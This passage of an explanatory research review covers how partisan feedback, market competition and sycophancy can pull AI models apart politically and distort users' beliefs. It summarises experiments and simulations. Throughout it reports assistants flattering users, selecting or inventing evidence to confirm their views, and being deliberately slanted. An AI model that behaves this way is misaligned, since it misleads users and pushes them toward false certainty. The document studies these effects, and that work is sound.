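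When two users ask about the same thing, such as employment in their town, the assistant can still choose different examples and explain different terms. But it should give both the same probability of job losses, unless one has supplied relevant evidence. A researcher could test this by asking for that probability many times with the owner's history and many times with the waiter's. Suppose the answers average 70% with the owner's history and 45% with the waiter's, while a second batch with the owner's history averages 68%. Chance then accounts for about 2 points of the 25-point gap, and the difference between the users' histories accounts for the other 23 or so.

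Grok's answers on climate change fail such a test, since a user's doubts are not evidence about the climate. ChatGPT's softer answers about illegal voting are harder to judge. They reach the same conclusion, but if they leave readers less sure of it, the assistant has changed what those readers learn. Bisbee and colleagues also found that ChatGPT recommended health-food restaurants disproportionately to its most left-wing persona. This is a stereotype and may annoy users, but it doesn't give them false information.

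Asking for a probability would not catch an assistant that gives both users the same number but supports it with different studies. To detect this, researchers would need people who don't know who each answer was for to estimate the risk of job losses from that answer alone. On abortion, there is no correct number to compare answers with. An assistant that gives each side the opinion that side prefers has not misstated a fact, but users may mistake a reply that partly repeats their own opinion for an independent judgement.

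## How separate audiences can drive assistants apart

When companies train on ratings from similar groups of users, their assistants may mirror each user, but the ratings do little to push the assistants toward different sides. But if one assistant's users were mostly conservative, another's were mostly liberal, and each company trained on its own users' ratings, the assistants could come to favor different sides without anyone intending it. A company could also slant its assistant on purpose to win a particular audience.

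### Learning only from the users you have

*Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and Kwon, 2020) simulated this kind of loop with prediction programs that competed for users. Each user picked one program, and only that program received the user's data for further training. In one simulation, four programs learned to recognise five hand gestures. They used the same learning method but started with different small samples. When users picked at random, all four programs stayed about equally good at every gesture. When users were good at picking a program that recognised their gesture correctly, each program became good at one or two gestures and poor at the rest.

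Users can benefit from this. In the simulations, people got better predictions when they could tell which program suited them, even though each program became less accurate for the population as a whole. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) proves that in a broad class of such systems, an outcome is stable only if each group of users ends up with a single service. It also finds that repeated retraining produces better results with several services than with one.

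A program that specialises in fists has at least learned something true about fists, but an assistant that learns from approval can specialise by telling its users what they already believe. Those users may be more satisfied and less well informed.

Törnberg and colleagues call the political version of the loop the *centrifugal alignment spiral*. People with different politics choose different models, their feedback moves those models apart, and the new differences influence what people choose next. They report Heseltine's experiment on how Democrats and Republicans choose assistants, which is evidence that politics affects choice. They also trained models to find out whether feedback moves them apart, and then simulated the whole loop.

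### Training copies of one model on opposite feedback

The researchers trained two copies each of three freely available models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, all much smaller than the models behind leading assistants. One copy of each received feedback that was 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, and the other received the reverse.

The feedback came from synthetic users, 50 for each question. The model wrote eight answers to each of 500 political questions from Pew surveys, choosing one of the survey's options in each answer. Synthetic Democrats preferred answers with the option most popular among real Democrats to answers with the least popular option, and synthetic Republicans did the same with Republican opinion. The training method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts a model directly from such comparisons, without a separate reward model.

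Both copies of each model then answered 160 new questions, chosen because Democrats and Republicans disagreed about them most. The questions contained no information about who was asking. Over five runs, the two copies of Qwen chose different answers on an average of 40.9% of the questions, the copies of GPT-OSS on 20.6%, and the copies of Mistral on 12.1%.

Copies can also differ by chance or in ways unrelated to party. To check the political direction of the differences, the researchers scored each survey answer by taking the share of Democrats who had chosen it and subtracting the share of Republicans. In every run, for all three models, the copy trained mostly on Democratic feedback had the higher average score. This is better evidence than the share of answers that differed, because the main experiment had no pairs trained on the same mix of feedback to show how often copies diverge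 by chance.

The average political difference was also much smaller than the 40.9% might suggest. With this training, it works out at 2.4 to 4.5 percentage points in the runs that Törnberg and colleagues used to set up their simulation. Many of the differing answers must therefore have had little partisan meaning or cancelled one another out.

Weaker training had much less effect. Training Qwen and Mistral on the feedback once instead of twice, with a third of the learning rate, produced copies that differed on only 3.1% and 3.8% of the questions.

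The feedback was unusually one-sided too. If 55% of Democrats chose one option in the survey and 45% chose another, every synthetic Democrat would prefer the first. Real Democrats would disagree with one another, and many would rate an answer on its clarity or usefulness. Real audiences are probably more politically mixed. In Heseltine's paid task, the gap between the parties was about what a 60/40 split would produce in a market with two assistants. Törnberg and colleagues say they chose strong conditions to make the mechanism observable, not to estimate its size in real products.

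The experiment also did not test factual claims, because its survey questions ask for opinions, such as which policies people favour. It shows that partisan feedback can change which opinion a model picks from a list, but not whether the café owner would hear a different account of how minimum wages affect employment.

### Topics nobody rated

An audience's feedback would matter more if its effects spread to topics the audience never rated. To test whether they do, the researchers removed all training questions on one of four subjects: foreign policy; government, democracy and media; economic policy and welfare; or culture, identity and immigration. They trained new pairs on the other questions and tested them on the removed subject.

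Some models diverged even there, though the size and direction of the difference depended on the model, the subject and the wording of the instructions. The foreign policy test had only eight questions, so it is weak evidence by itself. Still, if the effect occurs in real assistants, conservative feedback about immigration could change what an assistant recommends about minimum wages.

The researchers used a smaller version of Qwen, with half a billion parameters, to test what happens when audiences share their feedback. The two copies differed on 31.9% of questions when each learned from its own partisan audience, and on 3.8% when both learned from the overall survey population. The copies received different random samples from that population, so the 3.8% also roughly indicates how much divergence chance produces. The researchers ran each condition only once.

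In a related test on the same small model, researchers increased the number of synthetic users per question from 10 to 50, without making the users' opinions more extreme or adding new questions. The copies moved further apart, so a partisan audience could keep pushing a model in one direction just by repeating the same opinions.

A model can also please a divided audience by adapting to each user. The researchers trained one copy of each model on balanced feedback, this time with a prompt that identified each user as a Democrat or a Republican. They then asked each copy the same questions twice, identifying the user as a Democrat once and as a Republican once. Mistral's answers depended substantially on the stated party. Qwen changed its answer on only 3% to 4% of questions, and those changes had almost no political direction. GPT-OSS's results varied with the format of the prompt.

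In the main experiment, Qwen's copies diverged most and Mistral's diverged least. A model that readily adapts to its users may be under less pressure to take a side, but with only one run per model, this is only a hint. If this explanation is right, assistants could give Democrats and Republicans different answers even in a market where they don't drift apart.

### Simulating the loop

In their simulation, Törnberg and colleagues gave each of 5,000 users and four assistants a position between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right). The users form two equally large groups, centred on −0.4 and 0.4. The assistants start close to 0, with small random differences.

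At each step, every user picks an assistant. Users are more likely to pick one that has a higher utility for them:

utility = −*α* × |*x* − *z*| + bonus for staying

Here *x* is the user's position, *z* is the assistant's, and *α* is how strongly users respond to political fit, as in the earlier formula for the gap between the parties. The bonus applies only to the assistant that the user picked last time, and is zero in the main simulation. Each assistant then moves:

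*z*(*t* + 1) = *z*(*t*) + *η*(*f* − *z*(*t*)) − *λz*(*t*)

The average feedback from the assistant's current users, *f*, roughly equals their average position. *η* sets how fast the assistant moves toward *f*, and *λ* sets how strongly it is pulled back toward the centre. In the main simulation, *η* is 0.05 and *λ* is 0.01.

To see what these numbers imply, suppose first that an assistant's audience never changes and is 90% right-wing. Its average position is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32. The assistant stops moving when the two pulls balance, at

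*z* = *ηf* / (*η* + *λ*) = 0.05 × 0.32 / 0.06 ≈ 0.27

With *λ* at 0.05, it stops at 0.16. More mixed audiences hold an assistant much closer to the centre:

| Right-wing share of a fixed audience | Audience's average position | Assistant stops at (*λ* = 0.01) | Assistant stops at (*λ* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 67% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

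The 67% row matches the earlier illustration, where Republicans were two thirds of Grok's users. ChatGPT's much larger audience is probably closer to an even split, which would keep ChatGPT near 0.

In the simulation, however, audiences change. An assistant that starts slightly to the right attracts slightly more right-wing users, moves toward them, and so attracts more. With *α* at 4, the assistants moved apart and their audiences separated. The assistants mostly kept their original order from left to right, with a correlation of 0.974 between starting and final positions, so small accidental differences at the start determined which assistant became the left-wing one.

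The researchers also ran a version in which users chose assistants as before, but the simulation shuffled their feedback among the assistants. Most of the divergence disappeared. Divergence also stayed small when all the assistants learned from everyone's feedback. Within the simulation, sorting by politics does little to drive assistants apart unless each one learns from its own users.

### When small differences grow

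A small lean can also shrink. An assistant moves outward only if its audience is further from the centre than it is, by enough to overcome the pull of *λ*. Whether that happens depends mainly on *α*, and a simplified calculation gives the approximate threshold.

Suppose the assistants' average position is 0 and one of them is slightly to the right, at *z*. It is closer by *z* to nearly every right-wing user than an assistant at the centre would be, so its utility for them is higher by *αz*. When *αz* is small, this raises their probability of choosing it by a proportion of about *αz*, and lowers left-wing users' probability by the same proportion. The average position of its audience becomes

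*f* ≈ *α* × *m* × *z*

where *m* is users' average distance from the centre, the mean of |*x*|. In the simulated population, *m* is about 0.41. Putting this into the rule for how assistants move gives

*z*(*t* + 1) ≈ [1 + *η*(*αm* − 1) − *λ*] × *z*(*t*)

The lean grows if the part in square brackets is larger than 1, which means

*αm* > 1 + *λ*/*η*

With *η* at 0.05 and *λ* at 0.01, *α* has to exceed about 2.9. With *λ* at 0.05, it has to exceed about 4.9.

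If *α* is 4, an assistant at 0.05 has an audience whose average position is about 0.08, so it moves outward. Its lean grows by about 2.2% per step at first, and at that rate would double in about 32 steps. If *α* is 2, the average is about 0.04, and the assistant moves back toward the centre even though most of its users are to the right. A step represents one round of training on feedback and has no fixed length, so we can't use the model to work out how many months or years the doubling would take.

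Growth slows as assistants move away from the center, because most of the users who agree with them have already joined. With two assistants and *α* = 4, the equations would settle with one assistant at about −0.26 and the other at about 0.26. At each step, nearly nine in ten users with clear political views would then choose the assistant closer to their views.

Heseltine's results fit several values of *α*, depending on the task and on *d* from the earlier formula, which nobody measured:

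| Gap between the parties | *α* if *d* is 0.10 | *α* if *d* is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.3 points (first task) | 1.03 | 2.07 |
| 19.9 points (later, paid task) | 2.02 | 4.03 |

Only 4.03 is above the threshold of 2.9, and none of the four values reaches 4.9. Even the larger gap implies growth only if *d* was below about 0.07. In the published simulations, too, the plausible values of *α* fall on both sides of the transition. The simulations can't show exactly where the transition is, because the researchers tried only whole numbers for *α* above 2. The main simulation's value of 4 is near the top of the estimated range, so its spiral shows what happens if people are about as sensitive to political fit as the evidence allows.

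The threshold also depends on how fast the models learn. Törnberg and colleagues estimated *η* from their training experiments at 0.017 to 0.019 for the weaker training and 0.038 to 0.070 for the stronger. If *λ* stays at 0.01, the threshold for *α* ranges from about 2.8 with the fastest learning to about 3.9 with the slowest.

Habit lowers the threshold, because small preferences add up over many choices when users tend to stay with the same assistant. The bonus for staying is set at 1.99 to match the 71% of Heseltine's participants who returned to an earlier choice. Adding it to the approximation makes the make-up of each audience about 1.6 times as sensitive to political fit, once users have had a few steps to settle. The threshold falls from 2.9 to about 1.8, and three of the four values in the table exceed it. This may count habit twice, because habit could already have contributed to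 the larger gap in the later task. But if users rarely switch, the loop can drive assistants apart even when users are not very sensitive to political fit.

If some Republicans in Heseltine's experiment chose Grok for its brand name, the gap between the parties overstates how strongly they responded to its answers. The true *α* is then lower, which weakens the spiral.

### When users are loyal to a brand

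Users who are loyal to an assistant's name can still shift it toward their views. They don't join or leave as it shifts, so its audience stays roughly fixed, as in the table of fixed audiences, and it moves only part of the way toward them.

Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, analyse a similar situation mathematically. Each user chooses their favourite platform with probability *τ*, and otherwise chooses whichever platform predicts best for them. The researchers prove that when *τ* is at least one half, there are cases in which every platform ends up fitting only the users who favour it, and at least one performs arbitrarily badly for the population as a whole. This can happen even when a single model could have served everyone well. They call this the *overspecialization trap*, and it arises because a platform can't learn about people who never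 use it.

The proof shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. It also concerns simple prediction models, whereas an AI assistant has already learned from a vast amount of text by people who will never use it. Narang and colleagues also show that a platform can escape the problem by training partly on its rivals' answers. In their experiments with film ratings, census data and Amazon reviews, this closed the gap in performance. Developers of language models already use a related technique, *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's output. Distillation counters the effect of separate audiences as long as the model being copied performs well for the whole population.

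Nobody outside the companies knows how much assistants learn from separate audiences. OpenAI has disclosed that it trains on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but companies publish little about whose ratings train which model, or how much those ratings matter compared with other training. The feedback loop between an assistant and its audience would be weaker if companies used paid raters recruited from the general public, or if users rated several assistants.

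It is also unclear whether people would respond to the differences that partisan training creates. Heseltine's participants chose among existing AI systems, not the copies that Törnberg and colleagues trained. The researchers suggest letting people choose between those copies without telling them which is which. If Democrats and Republicans chose alike, a difference of a few points between the models would not be enough to split users by party.

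### Choosing a slant to win customers

Companies can choose an assistant's position themselves, as newspapers do, rather than wait for user feedback to shift it. Economists have studied when this is profitable.

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) models readers who enjoy news that fits their beliefs but dislike heavy slant. Newspapers can slant a story without printing anything false. If unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one newspaper can report that 200,000 more people are out of work and that fears of recession are growing. Another can report that unemployment inched up by just 0.2 percentage points, and quote an investment strategist who thinks it is a good time to buy shares.

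The model expresses both beliefs and news as numbers. For a reader with belief *b*, the ideal report of data *d* is a mixture of the two:

report = *w* × *b* + (1 − *w*) × *d*

The weight *w* is larger when readers care more about hearing their beliefs confirmed, and smaller when they mind slant more. If all readers share a belief, competition lowers newspaper prices but doesn't make the news more accurate, because two competing newspapers slant toward the belief, as a monopoly does. By the same reasoning, if nearly everyone wants an assistant to confirm the same misconception, having more companies won't make assistants more accurate about it.

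The result changes when readers disagree. Suppose their beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the data are at 0 and *w* is 0.5. A monopoly that wants to keep all its readers aims at the middle and reports 0. Two competing newspapers slant toward −1.5 and 1.5, further out than their most extreme readers, and report −0.75 and 0.75. They move apart because similar newspapers have to undercut each other on price. Being further apart lets each charge more, and up to a point the higher price is worth more than the readers it loses in the middle.

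That reason disappears when price doesn't matter. *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, a review by Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), describes a model by Chan and Suen in which two outlets compete without setting prices and both take the same position. Companies with free versions of their assistants may compete for non-paying users this way, and for subscribers in the way Mullainathan and Shleifer describe.

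The effect of competition also depends on where a slant comes from. Gentzkow and colleagues conclude that competition usually reduces slant that owners impose on customers who want accurate news, since a rival can win those customers by slanting less. When customers want slant, competition can reduce or increase it. An owner who gives an assistant unpopular politics should therefore lose users to other companies, if users notice the slant and can switch easily.

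Customers may want slanted answers for two reasons. Someone with firm views may learn more from a source that shares them, because a warning from that source would be a strong reason to reconsider. She wants the source to select facts from her point of view, but gains nothing from false claims. Someone who simply enjoys being told she is right may also welcome false claims, so companies can profit from distorting the facts.

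The registered trial on star ratings could therefore have some commercial importance. If people mostly trust answers that agree with them, companies have a reason to show the café owner studies that support her views. Companies may also have a reason to tell her things that aren't true if people enjoy agreement for its own sake.

Newspapers respond to their readers' preferences. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, found that readers of American daily newspapers preferred like-minded news. These preferences accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in newspapers' slant and the owner's identity for far less, so most of the variation had other causes.

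In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, someone who reads two newspapers with opposite slants can recover all the facts, because each prints what the other leaves out. Many Americans use more than one chatbot and could do the same. But they would have to ask both chatbots the same question, and the chatbots would have to slant their answers only by leaving facts out, not by making them up.

A newspaper in these models gives all its readers the same report, but an assistant can agree with the café owner in one conversation and with her waiter in the next. A company that can please both has less reason to choose between them. A general-purpose assistant also has many users who came for help with code or recipes, and open partisanship could drive some of them away. Appealing to one political side therefore makes more sense for a small newcomer than for the market leader.

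### Developers who steer on purpose

Giving a model a political slant takes few resources. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) examined two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, that had received extra training on politically skewed text. He compared their language with that of congressional Democrats and Republicans, used another AI model to classify the viewpoints in the two models' policy proposals and their sentiment toward public figures, and gave them political tests. Both models leaned the intended way on every measure, although RightwingGPT used typically Republican phrases only slightly more than typically Democratic ones.

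All the ordinary chat models in Rozado's comparison leaned left overall. The raw models, which had not yet been trained to hold conversations, leaned left more mildly or scored near the centre. Raw models often answer incoherently, so their political slant is hard to measure. Even so, the difference suggests that much of an assistant's slant comes from the later stages of training, where developers have the most control.

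Some developers openly market politically slanted assistants, as Gab does with Arya. Among the large companies, xAI has made the most visible attempt to change how an assistant talks about politics. Under its published standing instructions in July 2025, Grok was not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, some praising Hitler, and xAI deleted the instruction and apologised.

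Steering an assistant does not reliably give it the politics that users expect. In the blind ratings from 2025, Grok was rated the most left-wing of the major models. But if Republicans choose an assistant because they expect it to be conservative, and its developer trains it on their feedback, its answers could become more conservative.

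## What agreeable and like-minded assistants do to beliefs

Assistants that give people different answers will divide the public only if people believe those answers. Mathematical models show how an agreeable assistant could mislead even someone who reasons carefully. In experiments, a short conversation with an agreeable assistant can make people more confident and their political attitudes more extreme. There is much less evidence that these changes last, or that like-minded assistants lead people to disagree about facts.

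### Three agreeing replies

Suppose the café owner thinks there is a 60% chance that the higher minimum wage will eliminate jobs in her town, and her waiter puts the chance at 40%. Each tells an assistant what they expect and gets three replies that agree with them.

How far they should move depends on the *likelihood ratio* of a reply. This is the probability of getting the reply if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, multiplies the odds of the claim by this ratio. If the owner thinks the assistant is twice as likely to back her claim when it is true, each agreeing reply doubles her odds. She starts at 60 to 40, or 1.5:

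1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12

Odds of 12 to 1 equal a probability of about 92%. The waiter's odds halve three times, from 0.67 to 0.083, which leaves him at about 8%. The gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to about 85.

If both people know that the assistant agrees with everyone, they also know that it would have replied the same way whether or not the claim was true. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so neither of them changes their belief.

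Many users probably suspect some flattery without dismissing everything they hear. Suppose the owner believes that the assistant automatically agrees half the time, and otherwise gives an honest view that is right two times out of three. She would expect it to agree 83% of the time if her claim is true and 67% of the time if it is false. Each agreement therefore multiplies her odds by 1.25, and three raise her confidence from 60% to about 75%. She should take a disagreement as seriously as one from an assistant that never flatters, because flattery can't explain it.

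The calculation also assumes that each reply brings new evidence. If all three replies rest on the same study, the second and third should add nothing, even when the assistant is honest.

### How a careful reasoner goes wrong

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate much longer conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They wanted to explain cases in which people become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 such cases.

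In the simulation, a user and a chatbot discuss a yes-or-no question for up to 100 rounds. The user starts out 50% confident in each answer. In each round she voices an opinion, and the more she believes something, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth. With probability π, its reply is sycophantic, and it reports whatever evidence, real or invented, will most strengthen the opinion she just voiced. Otherwise its reply is impartial, and it reports one of the two pieces at random. The user updates by Bayes' rule and assumes that every reply is impartial.

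Each reply has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so the user needs 12 more replies on one side than on the other to go from 50% to 99% sure. The researchers call it a catastrophic spiral when she becomes at least 99% sure of something false. They ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 rates of sycophancy. Such spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot and significantly more common when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, they happened half the time, and the side the user ended up on depended only on the opinion she happened to voice first.

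All the simulated users started with the same belief. When most replies were sycophantic, some users quickly became sure of the truth and others became sure of the opposite, so agreeable assistants could create disagreement as well as widen it.

Spirals were less common when the chatbot could not invent evidence, but still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At least one of the two pieces of evidence supports the false belief 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so a user who voices that belief can hear true evidence for it in up to 64% of replies, compared with 40% from an impartial chatbot. Once she is convinced, most of what she hears will keep supporting the false belief if π is above about 0.42.

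Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how often from its replies. She was misled much less often than a user who didn't know this. If the chatbot flattered her most of the time, she noticed, stopped trusting it and stayed unsure. But lower levels of flattery, with π between 0.1 and 0.5, still caused significantly more spirals than an impartial chatbot did. She was more vulnerable to a chatbot that selected true facts than to one that invented them, probably because selection is harder to detect.

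The first user is an "ideal Bayesian", in the title's phrase, only in the sense of calculating perfectly. This user is wrong about how the chatbot chooses its replies, and that mistake causes most of the damage. A user who understands how the chatbot works, and is unsure only of π, can't be misled often. Probability theory limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood to about 1 in 99, averaged over the values of π she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that even small risks can affect many people, because chatbots have so many users.

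The researchers suggest a realistic π of 50% to 70%, based on SycEval. That is probably too high, because SycEval's rates include warranted agreement.

### More confidence without more knowledge

Batista and Griffiths (2026) make a slightly different assumption in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Their assistant gives examples that would be typical if the user's stated belief were true, and the user mistakes them for a fair sample of the world. They prove that the average belief across many such users doesn't change, even though individual users become more confident.

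Suppose 100 people each think there is a 60% chance that a claim about job losses is true. In the model, 60 of them tell the assistant that they expect losses and 40 say they don't. The chance that an example shows job losses is two thirds if the claim is true and one third if it is false. After one example each, about 53 people have heard of losses and now put the chance at 75%, while the other 47 put it at 43%. The average is still 60%. After many rounds, about 60 people will be almost certain of losses and about 40 almost certain that there won't be any, whatever is happening to jobs. A poll that reported only the average would not show this split.

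Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a natural first guess is that they go up by two. The sequence 8-10-12 fits both rules, so it can't disprove that guess, whereas 2-8-14 can. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and got a new sequence from GPT-5.1. All the sequences the researchers prescribed followed the true rule.

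| How the assistant chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on what to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

When left to choose, GPT-5.1 had about the same effect as an assistant told to confirm people's guesses. In a fifth group, the assistant praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to show, and 11.8% found the rule. Praise was therefore probably not what held people back.

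The difference in discovery between sequences that fitted the guess and ones that contradicted it could be due to chance, but the difference between random sequences and ordinary GPT-5.1 is far too large to be. The confidence figures are a little less reliable, because 16.1% of the random-sequence group didn't give a final rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the assistant confirmed. Most people who saw random sequences never found the rule either, but they learned to doubt a wrong guess. A number puzzle is also very different from a political dispute, since nobody starts with a strong opinion about it.

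### Certainty, extremity and disagreement about facts

The café owner could become more certain, going from fairly sure to very sure that jobs will disappear. Her attitude could become more extreme, going from mild to strong opposition to the higher minimum wage. She and her waiter could also come to disagree about a fact, such as whether local employment fell after the last increase. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, people who accept the same employment figures can still hold extreme and opposite views of the policy because they care about different things.

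Rathje and colleagues measured how certain and how extreme people's views were. In the first of their three experiments, according to PsyPost, they randomly assigned 1,083 Americans to one of four GPT-4o chatbots. Three discussed gun control, of which one validated the participant's views, one questioned them, and one had no special instructions. The fourth talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

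Talking with the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more certain of them. PsyPost reports that the questioning chatbot had the opposite effect. Its article gives the direction of these changes but not their size, and the study was still an unreviewed preprint in January 2026.

In the third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, one-sided facts had more effect than validation on how extreme and how certain people were. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. So an assistant could be pleasant to talk to without making its users more extreme, as long as its facts were balanced. A company that only toned down the flattery might make the conversation less enjoyable and leave most of the effect on attitudes in place.

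People may not notice that facts are one-sided when those facts support their views. Rathje's participants tended to see the chatbot that validated their views as unbiased and the one that disagreed with them as highly biased.

An earlier study, *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), found something similar. In two experiments, 263 Americans researched a controversial topic, such as student loan forgiveness, and wrote a short essay. In the first experiment, 115 people used either an ordinary search engine or a neutral chatbot built on GPT-4, both of which drew on the same balanced collection of documents.

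Chatbot users asked more one-sided questions than search users did. The share of their queries that favoured their own view was 15 to 16 percentage points larger than the share that went against it. For search users, the gap was 1.5 points. But search users in this experiment also opened more articles on their own side (4.48 on average) than on the other (3.28), so their queries alone make search look more even-handed than it was.

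The neutral chatbot did not measurably change anyone's stated attitude, and essays were equally one-sided in all groups. However, chatbot users were more partisan than search users when they read two new articles afterwards. On a five-point scale, they agreed with the article on their own side 1.8 to 1.9 points more than with the opposing one, compared with 0.8 points for search users.

The second experiment compared the neutral chatbot with versions slanted toward or against the participant's view. With a like-minded chatbot, the difference between favourable and unfavourable queries grew to 43 points. Attitudes in this group moved 0.27 points further in their original direction on a six-point scale, while attitudes in the neutral group did not move on average. The difference between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance. People with a like-minded chatbot didn't rate it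 as significantly more biased than others rated the neutral one, but people did notice when a chatbot was slanted against them.

Real users seem to be worst at spotting a slant when it matches their own. This is a problem for the well-informed user in Chandra's model, who gets better at discounting the chatbot's replies as she learns how sycophantic it is.

### Being told you were right

Agreement also affects how people judge their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. They report that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

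The 49 per cent figure refers to percentage points. Humans endorsed the user's action in 39% of general requests for advice, and a relative increase of 49 per cent would bring that to 58%. But in a chart from the paper that The Decoder reproduces, the least agreeable model is at 77%, 38 points above the human rate, and the most agreeable is at 94%, 55 points above it. The models endorsed users about 2 to 2.4 times as often as humans did.

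The 49% is an average over the general requests and a set of posts from Reddit, an online forum, according to Stanford (2026), the researchers' university. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues gives the two gaps as 47 and 51 points, which average 49. The 51-point gap is large partly because the researchers picked posts whose writers other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, which made the human rate zero. The rates for general advice leave out answers that neither clearly endorsed the user's action nor clearly declined to, so only 885 of the typical model's 3,027 answers counted.

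The preprint reports two of the experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI response that either supported them or told them they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI for eight rounds. Both used seven-point scales.

| Difference between sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
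|---|---|---|
| How right people thought they were | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In the imagined conflicts, the effects held whether the AI was made to sound human or machine-like. The sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, so what it left out may have mattered, as with one-sided facts.

These differences don't measure the effect of agreement alone. At least in the imagined conflicts, the comparison AI sided against the user, so the difference combines the effect of hearing "you were right" with the effect of hearing "you were wrong".

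*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one instead. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right, so both results can be true. But some of Cheng's effect may have come from the criticism the comparison group received.

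### Fact-checkers from the other side

The strongest evidence against the fragmentation concern comes from experiments by He and colleagues, who built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to express left-leaning principles, and the other did the same for the right. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale, then rated each headline again after questioning a chatbot about it. In the first experiment, 412 people used both chatbots. In the second, 293 people chose which chatbot to use after seeing examples of each one's news sources.

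People chose largely by politics. Of the liberals, 88.8% picked the left-leaning chatbot, and 64.2% of the conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Conservatives were therefore 53 points more likely than liberals to pick the right-leaning chatbot, a far larger gap than the 19.9 points between Democrats and Republicans in Heseltine's paid task. The sources made each chatbot's politics obvious, and there was no neutral option. Among moderates, 75.4% also chose the left-leaning chatbot, so political fit doesn't explain all of its popularity with liberals.

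This sorting did little to stop people from learning the truth. The table shows how much trust changed on average.

| Headline and verdict | Used both chatbots | Chose one chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, almost regardless of the chatbot's politics. In the first experiment, trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the chatbot shared the participant's politics, but the researchers call the difference negligible. The chatbot's politics mattered more for true headlines that favoured the other side, which gained less trust if participants also saw the chatbot as politically distant. For false headlines, sharing the participant's politics made no difference.

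The left-leaning chatbot labelled 88% to 91% of headlines correctly and the right-leaning one 80% to 91%, partly because the researchers told both to cite professional fact-checkers where possible. Liberals and conservatives who chose different chatbots therefore usually got the same verdict on a headline. Even strong sorting between assistants with a visible political slant is not enough to fragment people's beliefs about facts if the assistants give the same answers.

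But people also believed wrong verdicts. Suppose the chatbots had disagreed about a true headline, and the left-leaning one was right. Going by the second column, its users' trust would rise by 1.09 points and the other chatbot's users' trust would fall by 1.02, which puts them 2.11 points further apart. The left-leaning chatbot attracted 88.8% of liberals and 35.8% of conservatives, so the average gap between the two camps would grow by

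(0.888 − 0.358) × 2.11 ≈ 1.1 points

That is a large change on a five-point scale. Real assistants do disagree like this, as when Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts on X.

The second experiment also showed a small sign of division. At first, liberals and conservatives trusted true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press about equally. After their chosen chatbots confirmed those headlines, conservatives trusted the headlines a little less than liberals did. The researchers suggest that some conservatives may have distrusted the fact-checking sites the chatbots cited.

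Participants rated each headline again immediately after hearing the verdict, and no comparison group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot. Some participants may have changed their ratings because they had thought about the headline for longer or felt the researchers expected them to. These influences could exaggerate the effects of both right and wrong verdicts.

### Which changes last

Rathje's, Sharma's and He's experiments compared people's views before and after a single session. They show that attitudes can become more extreme and beliefs about facts can change within minutes, but not how long these changes last.

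Longer-term evidence goes against the idea that certainty keeps building up. Ibrahim and colleagues ran five main studies with 3,075 participants in total. The longest randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters, such as relationships and career decisions, with it every other day for three weeks. Participants with the sycophantic AI were more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one. Their certainty stayed flat or declined slightly during the study.

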